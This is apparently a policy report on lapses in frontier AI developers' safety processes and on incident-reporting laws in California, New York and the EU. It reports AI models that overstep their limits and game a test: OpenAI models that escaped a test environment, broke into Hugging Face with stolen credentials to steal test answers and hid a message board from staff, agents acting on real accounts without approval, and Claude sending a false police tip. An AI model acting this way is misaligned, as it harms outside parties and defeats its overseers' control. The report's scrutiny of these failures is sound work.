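The break-in at Hugging Face weakened OpenAI's position. The models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI may still have been right in February, since that dispute concerned a different model. It might also argue that a hacking test is not the kind of internal use the rule covers. Still, staff failed for weeks to notice models conspiring to cheat,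 which is close to what the safeguards were supposed to catch.

Several experts went further and argued that the models had reached the critical threshold. If so, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The table compares that threshold's definition, as Nolan describes it, with what was known about the incident in July.

| Part of the "critical" definition | What was known | Room for dispute |
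|---|---|---|
| The model finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits for them without human help | The models used an unknown flaw to get from the test environment to the internet | Little |
| It can do this across many well-defended, real-world systems | The models escaped from OpenAI's environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they used stolen credentials | Two organisations may not count as many |
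| The flaws are "of all severity levels" | The severity of the flaws was unclear | The most serious kind, such as flaws that give deep control of an operating system, may be missing |
| Alternatively, the model devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal | The models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, without human guidance | The attack may not have been new, and Hugging Face may not have been well defended |

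The alternative in the last row looks harder for OpenAI to dismiss, because it requires only one target and does not mention severity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not cross the line, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. Nolan asked the company whether the models met the critical standard. OpenAI did not answer, but promised to publish a technical report after its review.

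By early September OpenAI had deployed Astra, according to Senator Blumenthal's office, so it had not stopped releasing models for long. OpenAI may have concluded that the July models were below the threshold, or that it had already specified the safeguards it needed. If it concluded neither, this would arguably be the most serious lapse of these cases, because the framework required OpenAI to halt development, not just obtain another approval.

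The experts raised this possible lapse far sooner than anyone had raised the test in India. OpenAI published its first account of the break-in on 21 July, and Fortune printed the experts' argument four days later. In July, unlike at the time of the India test, everyone could read the rule and knew roughly what the models had done.

Other outsiders found incidents because they were affected by them or ran their own tests. Representative Casar's office cites a disclosure by Britain's AI Security Institute that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real accounts and services. According to Bot Mutiny, the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had edited its wikis without approval.

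Senator Blumenthal's office raised a case that looks more like a failure to report. Researchers who investigated the hijacking of a German website by AI agents suggested that OpenAI had known about it by June and had taken steps to cut off access. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI found out and why it had not disclosed the hijacking. If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI knew enough to act weeks before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

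### Anthropic's report on Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic disclosed the other contrasting case itself. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions that its model Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude encountered a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

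In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2026).

The false tip was an unintended action by a model and at worst a minor incident. The delay is closer to a safety-process lapse, but it would count as one only if Anthropic had committed to watch for such actions or report them within a certain time, and it is not clear that it had. The timing is still awkward for Anthropic, which on 30 July had disclosed its models' break-ins at outside companies and said that it had stopped testing them on cybersecurity problems. It evidently did not find the false tip until weeks later, perhaps because it was looking mainly at hacking tests.

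Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a case that embarrassed it. But it could not have kept the matter entirely private once it had told the police, who were free to talk about it. A developer that finds an approval missing from its own files is under much less pressure to disclose it, because there may be nobody outside the company to notify.

Detection comes late partly because there are so many records to review. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents that autumn, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

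## What the law now requires developers to record and report

When Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval in 2022, no AI safety law required Microsoft or OpenAI to report it. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws requiring frontier developers to report some incidents to officials. All three define a reportable incident mainly by the harm it causes, so a skipped review that harms nobody usually falls outside the definition. But the laws also impose other duties, such as following a published safety framework, that would have covered some of the earlier lapses.

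California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a similar one in Illinois.

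The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act states these duties briefly, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the details. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

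| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
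| Reportable incident | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm | Same four kinds | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
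| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports where necessary, but not incident reports |
| Records | Unredacted copies of published documents, for five years | Same | Model evaluations for 10 years after release, and incident records for at least five |
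| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage the most serious risks | No section of its own | The EU's general whistleblower directive |

### Which incidents count

Under SB 53, a developer must report any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or alters or copies them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
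2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

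Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone comes to harm. Under the first definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of its best model until someone died or was injured. This gap is strange because a company cannot take back a model once somebody else has a copy.

New York uses the same definitions as California but sets a shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by taking a long time to reach a formal conclusion. California's 15 days run from when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word that leaves more room for argument.

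The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, so a single death can be enough. The European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance that model providers' reporting duty is separate from the duty on companies that supply high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems.

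The code also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights. But under the code, the Act's definitions prevail in any conflict, and the relevant definition does not mention such breaches. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that has not yet harmed anyone.

The code covers near misses, though companies need not report each one. A company may have to update its Model Report, the document about a model's risks that it sends to the AI Office, after a near miss. If a serious incident later occurs, the company must also report any related pattern it has found, such as data on earlier near misses.

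### Frameworks, published reports and false statements

Other parts of the laws contain the duties most relevant to process lapses. In California and New York, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Before these laws, a company that ignored its own framework faced embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit from investors or customers, but now the state attorney general can seek a fine.

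A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, and their results, no later than the day it releases a new model. A system card can serve this purpose. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The weakness of these rules is that developers write their own frameworks. The frameworks must address ten topics, but the laws do not set a minimum testing time or require approval from any particular board. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. Companies can also change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

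American law requires developers to keep few records. A company that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years, but neither state requires it to record who approved a release or which steps staff skipped. In Europe, companies that follow the code must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a record of an approval. Companies that follow the code must also describe the resources their evaluation teams received.

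The Commission has a good practical reason for wanting companies to keep records continuously. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, evidence of what led up to an incident is often scattered, and companies can easily lose or overwrite it before they realise they need it.

### Protection for people who report

In California, developers may not punish "covered" employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered, so a product engineer who noticed a missing approval would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

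That engineer might still be protected by an older California law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers employees who report violations of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection, which now covers more than it did in 2024 because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This may be SB 53's most useful effect for people who notice skipped steps.

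SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. OpenAI said it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking. This rule could have mattered to him if he had been a covered employee and his memo about security had met the law's test for a serious danger.

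Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that officer.

New York's final law omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The state's general labour law may still protect employees there. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The code adds little, because it lists a ban on retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

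Neither SB 53 nor the code protects an employee who takes a concern to a journalist. The Right to Warn signatories asked for that protection in 2024, at least for employees who go to the press as a last resort. Most of the lapses at OpenAI became public through the press or the courts.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers must still comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

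Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

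If Congress overrides the state laws, the details of the federal law will matter more for process lapses than for disasters. A federal power to block dangerous models could be stronger than anything in SB 53, but it would not replace the duty to follow a published framework unless Congress also included that duty.

### Five past cases under the new laws

As written, the American laws would not have covered most of the older cases because of their thresholds. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about a fifth of the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its 2022 revenue was also far below the $500 million threshold, so it would not have counted as a large developer in 2023. The EU's lower compute threshold would probably have covered GPT-4.

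The table ignores these limits in order to test the definitions themselves. It assumes that OpenAI was a large frontier developer, that its models were frontier models and that all three laws were in force.

| Case | Reportable incident? | Other duties in California and New York | Other duties under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No. The worst known harm was abuse from a chatbot. | Possibly broken. If OpenAI's framework had required the Deployment Safety Board's approval, the test would have breached it. If the test counted as a release, OpenAI also had to publish its risk assessments by then. | Probably not broken, because a test in India would not have put the model on the European market. |
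| GPT-4 Turbo dispute, 2023 | No. The dispute was over whether the model needed a review. | Probably not broken. Murati testified that she made sure the review took place, and Altman's reported misstatement was to a colleague. | Probably not broken, but OpenAI would have had to keep track of key decisions, which could have included this one. |
| One-week test of GPT-4o, 2024 | No. The tests found no severe risk. | Probably broken, because the system card came out 87 days after the launch. The short schedule broke no rule in the framework. | OpenAI would have had to describe the evaluation team's resources to the AI Office, probably including its time. |
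| Pledge of 20% of compute, 2023 | No. Too little research is not an incident. | Possibly broken, if the pledge or OpenAI's later account of it was materially misleading. The framework did not include the pledge. | Managers must oversee "appropriate" computing resources for staff who manage risk, but the code sets no percentage. |
| Breach of the staff forum, 2023 | No. The hacker took design details, not weights, and nobody was injured. | Probably not broken. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, which the hacker did not reach. | Probably not broken, because no model was involved in the breach. |

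None of the five cases would have been a reportable incident under any of the laws. This supports the view that harm-based definitions miss most process lapses, although the five cases are not a random sample. The laws' other duties cover more of these lapses, but only the GPT-4o case looks like a probable violation, because of the late system card, not the week of testing.

Even there, OpenAI could have argued that a few sentences in its launch-day announcement were enough of a summary, because they stated that GPT-4o scored no higher than medium in any risk category. A court might have agreed, since neither state specifies a length. Still, a firm deadline would have pushed OpenAI to publish more in May, when readers could have compared the results with the schedule.

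The India test is the hardest case because Microsoft ran it with a model that OpenAI had trained. SB 53's duties apply to whoever trains a frontier model, so Microsoft would not have been responsible just for using GPT-4 in Bing. OpenAI might have been, because it made the model available to Microsoft. SB 53 excludes sharing a model with a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so OpenAI could have argued that the India test was an evaluation. That argument looks weak because the testers were ordinary Bing users.

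If a regulator had rejected that defence, the publication rule would have had more effect than the incident rule could. OpenAI would have had to publish a report on GPT-4 by the time the test began, several months before it announced the model. Companies would then break the law by giving the public access to a secret model, whether or not they had consulted the safety board.

The bans on false statements are harder to apply. SB 53's ban covers private statements as well as public ones, so it might cover Altman's reported claim to the directors about three approvals for GPT-4. But the ban applies to statements by the developer, and it is unclear whether a chief executive speaks for the developer when he addresses his own board. Microsoft's denial of the India test in 2024 was public and turned out to be wrong. A regulator would still have had to show that Microsoft counted as a frontier developer,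 that the statement concerned catastrophic risk and that it was not an honest mistake.

The compute pledge raises a similar problem, since a broken promise is not necessarily a false statement. The best evidence against OpenAI would be Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic. If executives believed that when they announced the pledge in July 2023, the announcement was misleading. OpenAI could still argue that research on future models is not "management of catastrophic risk" in the law's sense.

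More importantly, neither American law requires a developer to tell the state that it has broken its own framework, so an illegal lapse can remain unknown. The attorney general can sue only after learning of the breach from an employee, a journalist or an outsider who compares the company's promises with its publications.

SB 53's internal reporting channel could have helped with GPT-4 Turbo. If Murati had counted as a covered employee and had used it to report that Altman misquoted the lawyers to avoid a required review, the company would have had to share her report with the other directors, but not Altman, within about three months. In fact, Sutskever sent her screenshots to three directors in a disappearing email.

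### Filings and enforcement so far

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are confidential and the first official summary is not due until January 2027. Incident reports to the EU are not public either. The Commission published a template for them in November 2025 (MLex, 2025). It does not appear to have announced a fine against a model provider for failing to report.

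The first large test of SB 53 was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The state decided that it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the law's definitions. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The provision on deceiving the developer came closest to applying, because the models had hidden a message board from staff, but it also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk.

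So the law's incident rule missed a real break-in by models that had escaped their developer's controls, as well as quieter lapses that it was never likely to catch. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's earlier, broader bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

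The break-in looks much more like a reportable event under the EU code, which specifically mentions cyberattacks. If so, OpenAI had five days to tell the AI Office after learning that its models were involved. Neither appears to have said whether OpenAI did so.

The framework duty has led to more specific accusations. In February 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI might have skipped safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 was already in force, so a breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could also have broken the law. In September, the group argued that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 with its Astra releases. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", but had not done so.

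The September complaint is a good example of what the law can catch, because anyone can check OpenAI's website for a missing public document.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he alleges a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack, and Holtzclaw (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, describes a complaint about inadequate safeguards in the company's products. SB 53 does not prescribe safeguards, so to win a claim under it on that basis, Bonta would need to show that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework. The fine would be at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

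Newsom has since proposed changing the law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published two days after the lawsuit, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training and release. It would also let officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The governor has already signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that independently assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

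Independent testing could help with process lapses if the testers can see approvals and schedules as well as models.

### The argument over wider reporting

Developers have a reasonable case against reporting much more than they do now. Their staff run enormous numbers of tests, partly to find misbehavior, and models misbehave in many of them. If companies had to report every odd result or late form, officials might receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one. A company afraid of a fine would probably report too much, and its staff would spend time on paperwork instead of safety.

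The other concern is security, because a detailed report on how a model escaped from a test could teach an attacker to break the same controls, and a government office holding many such reports would be an attractive target. California's legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

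Both objections apply much more to reporting every strange thing a model does than to reporting missed safety steps. A developer releases a limited number of major models each year and requires a limited number of approvals for each. If it misses enough approvals to overwhelm a regulator with reports, the regulator needs to know. A report can also be short and reveal no secrets, giving only the model's name, the missed step, its due date and whether staff later completed it. For example, knowing that Microsoft lacked an approval in India would not help anyone attack GPT-4.

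Regulators can also set different deadlines for different kinds of reports, as the EU code does. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure but 15 days to report serious harm to property, and it can report near misses as totals. A state could require immediate notice of a release without approval and a quarterly list of smaller omissions.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had fought before the law passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the Hugging Face incident. The company may have changed its mind because of what its models did, or it may want to help write rules that it now expects anyway. OpenAI could also afford stricter reporting more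 easily than a small competitor could, although exempting companies below a high revenue threshold would largely remove that advantage.

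## What the known cases say about lapses that never surfaced

Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to report skipping its own safety review, so the public still learns of such lapses mostly from insiders. Outsiders know enough about five lapses at OpenAI and Microsoft to compare them. These cases give a fair idea of how long a lapse can stay hidden, but a very poor idea of how many are hidden now.

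### Five lapses compared

The table sets out how each lapse reached the public and how long that took.

| Case | Required step | Record at the time | Who knew | Route to the public | Disclosure lag | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4, late 2022 | Deployment Safety Board approval, correctly reported to the directors | Yes, the approval documents | Toner and anyone else who had seen the documents | Hagey's book excerpt, March 2025 | About 27 months | The documents, and why Altman said three |
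| Test of GPT-4 in India, late 2022 | Safety board approval before public use | No known record of the omission | Some staff, and later McCauley | Kokotajlo, in The New York Times, June 2024 | About 19 months | The number of users, and any investigation |
| Pledge of 20% of compute, July 2023 | Compute for research on controlling very capable AI | Yes, quarterly budgets | The Superalignment team and the executives who refused its requests | Leike's posts and Fortune's report, May 2024 | At most 10 months | The total, the schedule and the amount delivered |
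| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | An accurate account of whether the model needed a review | Yes, Slack messages and Sutskever's memo | Murati and Kwon, then Sutskever and three directors | Hagey's reporting, March 2025, then sworn testimony | At least 16 months | Altman's version, and a dated approval |
| One-week test of GPT-4o, May 2024 | Rigorous testing and review before release | Yes, test plans and results | The Preparedness team, executives and the Safety Advisory Group | The Washington Post, July 2024 | About 2 months | The dates of the tests and of the group's advice |

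Most of these lags are approximate. The one for India is counted from November 2022, when a user there complained about the chatbot, but the test may have begun earlier. The GPT-4 Turbo lag is a minimum, because nobody has dated Altman's remark to Murati. The remark was in the memo that the directors had before they dismissed him in November 2023, and the public first heard of the dispute 16 months later through Hagey's reporting, which Windows Central summarised. The lag for the compute pledge is a maximum, because the shortage cannot have begun before OpenAI made the promise.

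The theft from OpenAI's staff forum is not in the table because no known rule required the company to announce it.

The median lag between a lapse and its disclosure is about 16 months, and only the compute shortage and the GPT-4o test came out within a year. If lapses still take this long to surface, more than half of those from late 2025 that will ever become public would still be secret in December 2026. The true lags are probably longer, since a lapse that takes ten years to come out cannot be in the table yet. The shortage of detailed cases from the past year is therefore little evidence that developers have improved. Some lapses may now surface faster because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, as they did within days of the Hugging Face disclosure.

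In February 2023, Fortune (2023) and *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai) reported on the chatbot's tests in India, but no one publicly alleged a missing approval until 16 months later.

Microsoft's confirmation may have taken much longer still. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam dates it after The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, which came out more than three years after the test. Other accounts suggest an earlier date.

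The lag also seems to depend on how many people knew. A whole team had to rush the GPT-4o tests, and a newspaper reported it within two months. Very few people would have known both what Altman told the directors about the enhancements and what the approval documents showed, and the discrepancy took more than two years to become public. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, though this one would make sense. If it holds, the lapses most likely to stay secret are those that only one or two people noticed.

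### From a lapse to a public account

A lapse becomes public only if someone notices it, keeps evidence, is willing to speak, and finds a reporter, a court or a legislator.

Toner noticed the missing approvals because she asked for documents that most directors would not have requested. The evidence in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute survived partly because Murati and Sutskever spent months documenting Altman's conduct, according to The Decoder. An employee who isn't planning to accuse anyone has little reason to save a short exchange about a review.

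Even executives can be deterred from speaking up. The Decoder reports that when Murati raised problems directly with Altman, he brought human resources staff to her one-to-one meetings for several weeks, until she decided not to share her concerns with the board. She later changed her mind, but a junior employee with a mortgage and unsold OpenAI shares might not have.

Speaking up inside a company may also achieve nothing. Madhyamam quotes the researcher Jacob Hilton describing the India test as "kind of completely ignored".

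The estimated total number of lapses is the number of known lapses divided by the share that eventually becomes public. If half of all lapses surface, five known cases imply about 10 lapses, five of them still hidden. If only one in twenty surfaces, the same five cases imply about 100, with 95 still hidden.

Fairly small changes in people's behaviour could account for the difference. Suppose each of the four steps has the same chance of success, independent of the others. About half of all lapses surface if that chance is 84% (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5), but only about one in twenty if it is 47%. In reality the steps are linked, because someone who saves screenshots is probably already thinking of speaking, but this doesn't make *p* any easier to guess.

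Even if *p* were known exactly, the range would be wide. If one lapse in twenty surfaces, roughly 50 to 200 lapses could plausibly produce five known cases. Two of the five, the enhancements and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, also came out through the same source, Hagey's reporting on Altman's dismissal. Without the dismissal, the public might know of only three lapses, and the two estimates would fall to 6 and 60 even though OpenAI's safety work would have been the same.

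Nothing in the five cases shows which estimate is closer, but the number of steps that were due limits how many could have been skipped. The Deployment Safety Board cannot have been bypassed 100 times by late 2023 if, as Microsoft told the British government that October, it had reviewed only "several" frontier models. A total near 100 would have to consist mostly of other lapses, such as tests that staff never ran, papers they filed late or teams that went without promised resources. Many of these might be trivial. Reporters prefer serious stories, so the hidden lapses may be less serious on average than the known ones, although people also have stronger reasons to hide a serious lapse.

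Estimating *p*, the share of lapses that become public, requires a way of finding lapses that does not depend on leaks. An auditor could randomly sample past releases and check whether each required step took place. If the auditor found ten lapses and two were already public, roughly one in five lapses surfaces, and five known cases would imply about 25 in total. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of a frontier developer. The existing witnesses' accounts cannot substitute for one because the witnesses shared information with each other.

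### Accounts from people in conflict

The known cases could also make OpenAI look worse than it was. Nearly all of them come from people who had lost a dispute with the company or left it unhappy. People have little reason to leak a memo showing that a review took place on time, and reporters have little reason to publish one, so outsiders learn about some of the failures but almost none of the successes.

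Calculating a failure rate requires counting the steps that staff completed as well as the ones they missed. Five lapses in 20 required steps would be a failure rate of 25%. Five in 500 would be 1%, which is still not good for work of this kind but would indicate a much more reliable company. OpenAI has never published the number of steps its rules required in those years.

The witnesses collected examples to show that Altman was untrustworthy, not to survey safety work. The blogger thezvi, who is no defender of Altman, concluded in *OpenAI #12* that the story that Altman was dismissed over AI safety was false and was spread largely by his allies and by people hostile to those who worry about AI. If that is right, the safety examples emerged incidentally from a dispute about honesty. There could be many more lapses that were no use to either side, or these could be nearly all there were.

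Retelling an account can make the charge more serious, even when the change is small. Fortune (2024) wrote that Leike had come to see that management had no intention of giving his team resources "as promised", but his public posts did not mention the 20% promise. In The Decoder's summary, Altman misinformed "the board" about GPT-4 Turbo, but Murati testified that he had misinformed her.

Collections of such accounts have a similar problem, because a reader who counts their entries will count some events several times. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a long compilation by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which drew on lawsuits, open letters, social media posts and press reports. Much of it was already public, but a compilation like this is useful for finding sources.

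When a witness holds a grudge, there is reason to look for support from the other side. The accounts of the India test, the GPT-4o schedule and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute have some, from Microsoft, an OpenAI representative and Kwon respectively. The accounts of the compute shortage and the three enhancements rest mainly on one side's word.

### Unwritten, kept inside or misreported

Information about a lapse can go missing in three ways: nobody records the lapse, the company keeps the record private, or someone inside the company reports inaccurately on the safety step.

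The India test was probably never recorded as a missed approval. McCauley heard about it only in conversation, and Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, would be unlikely to deny the allegation if he had seen a record of the omission. This is uncertain, though, because Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead. If someone gave that advice by email, a record existed and the companies kept it internal. The advice would also make it less likely that Microsoft's staff forgot the rule. Madhyamam adds that nobody told OpenAI's leaders at the time, so the advice presumably came from more junior staff.

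The compute shortage was written down, in OpenAI's quarterly budgets, and kept inside. Whether anyone compared those budgets with the 20% is another matter.

The hurried testing of GPT-4o is a similar case to the compute shortage. The preparations OpenAI's representative described in the Sun Journal would have left records such as calendars and invoices, but the system card did not include dates for the main tests.

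If the account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* is right, the case of the three enhancements involved misreporting inside the company. The directors had wrong information that reassured them, whereas having no information might have prompted them to ask for some.

The GPT-4 Turbo case also involved misreporting, because Kwon did not recognise the account of the legal advice that Altman gave Murati. Murati's messages and Sutskever's memo were records that then stayed inside the company for over a year, but the original fault was the inaccurate statement.

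Of the five known lapses, one (the India test) was probably unwritten, two were kept inside the company and two were misreported. Hidden lapses are unlikely to divide in the same way. Unwritten lapses probably make up well over a fifth of them, because they leave no documents for someone to leak or for a court to order a company to hand over. The India test may have surfaced anyway because it involved two companies and members of the public.

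An auditor would need a different method for each kind of lapse. An auditor who read budgets and schedules would have found the compute shortage and the week of testing. An auditor can catch misreporting by comparing what executives told the board with the original documents, as Toner did. Neither method would uncover a review that nobody started. To find one, the auditor has to list every model that reached users, including users in small tests, and ask for the approval for each. The list has to come from outside the safety team, such as from the engineers who run the servers, because the safety team's own list would omit any test it had never heard of.

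### How public assessments use this evidence

Researchers conducting two large assessments in 2026 had to decide how to handle records they could not see. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on AI risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the report, and Toner was an informal reviewer.

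The report describes an "information asymmetry" in which developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but do not disclose much of this. Bengio and colleagues give some legitimate reasons for keeping training data secret, such as protecting intellectual property, but also note that secrecy can hide bad practice. They found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standard external audits. They say evidence is still lacking on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments.

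This is a sound approach for a scientific review, which should not guess at what is in a company's files. But the review defines incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases in which AI has caused direct or indirect harm. A system built to that definition would have missed all five lapses, except perhaps the India test if the chatbot's abuse counted as harm. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the US government's Super Intelligence Force asked an official in October to set up incident-reporting mechanisms, but it does not specify whether missed checks would count.

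Bengio and colleagues mention whistleblower protection as one way to bring risks to the authorities' attention, since so much AI development happens out of public view. They discuss it as a governance tool and do not score companies on what insiders have said about them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. The grades rest largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute preferred company documents but acknowledged that investigative journalism had been important in revealing undisclosed practices. It also conceded that it could not verify what companies told it and had to assume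 that official reports were truthful. Microsoft's denial of the India test shows why that assumption is risky.

Insider accounts enter the Index mainly through an indicator on reporting culture, for which experts consider past whistleblowing cases, non-disparagement agreements, leaks and resignations linked to safety. The evidence can be hard to interpret. Reviewers counted it against OpenAI that the company had dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, although OpenAI gave a different reason. A panel reading press reports cannot settle such a dispute.

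The institute's guidance suggests giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, to reward companies that reform. This is reasonable for judging how a company treats its staff today, but it would work badly for lapses. The false report about GPT-4's enhancements took about 27 months to come out. If assessors counted from the event, the evidence would have lost half its weight before it became public. Counting from the date of disclosure would avoid this, but assessors would sometimes blame a company for problems it has since fixed.

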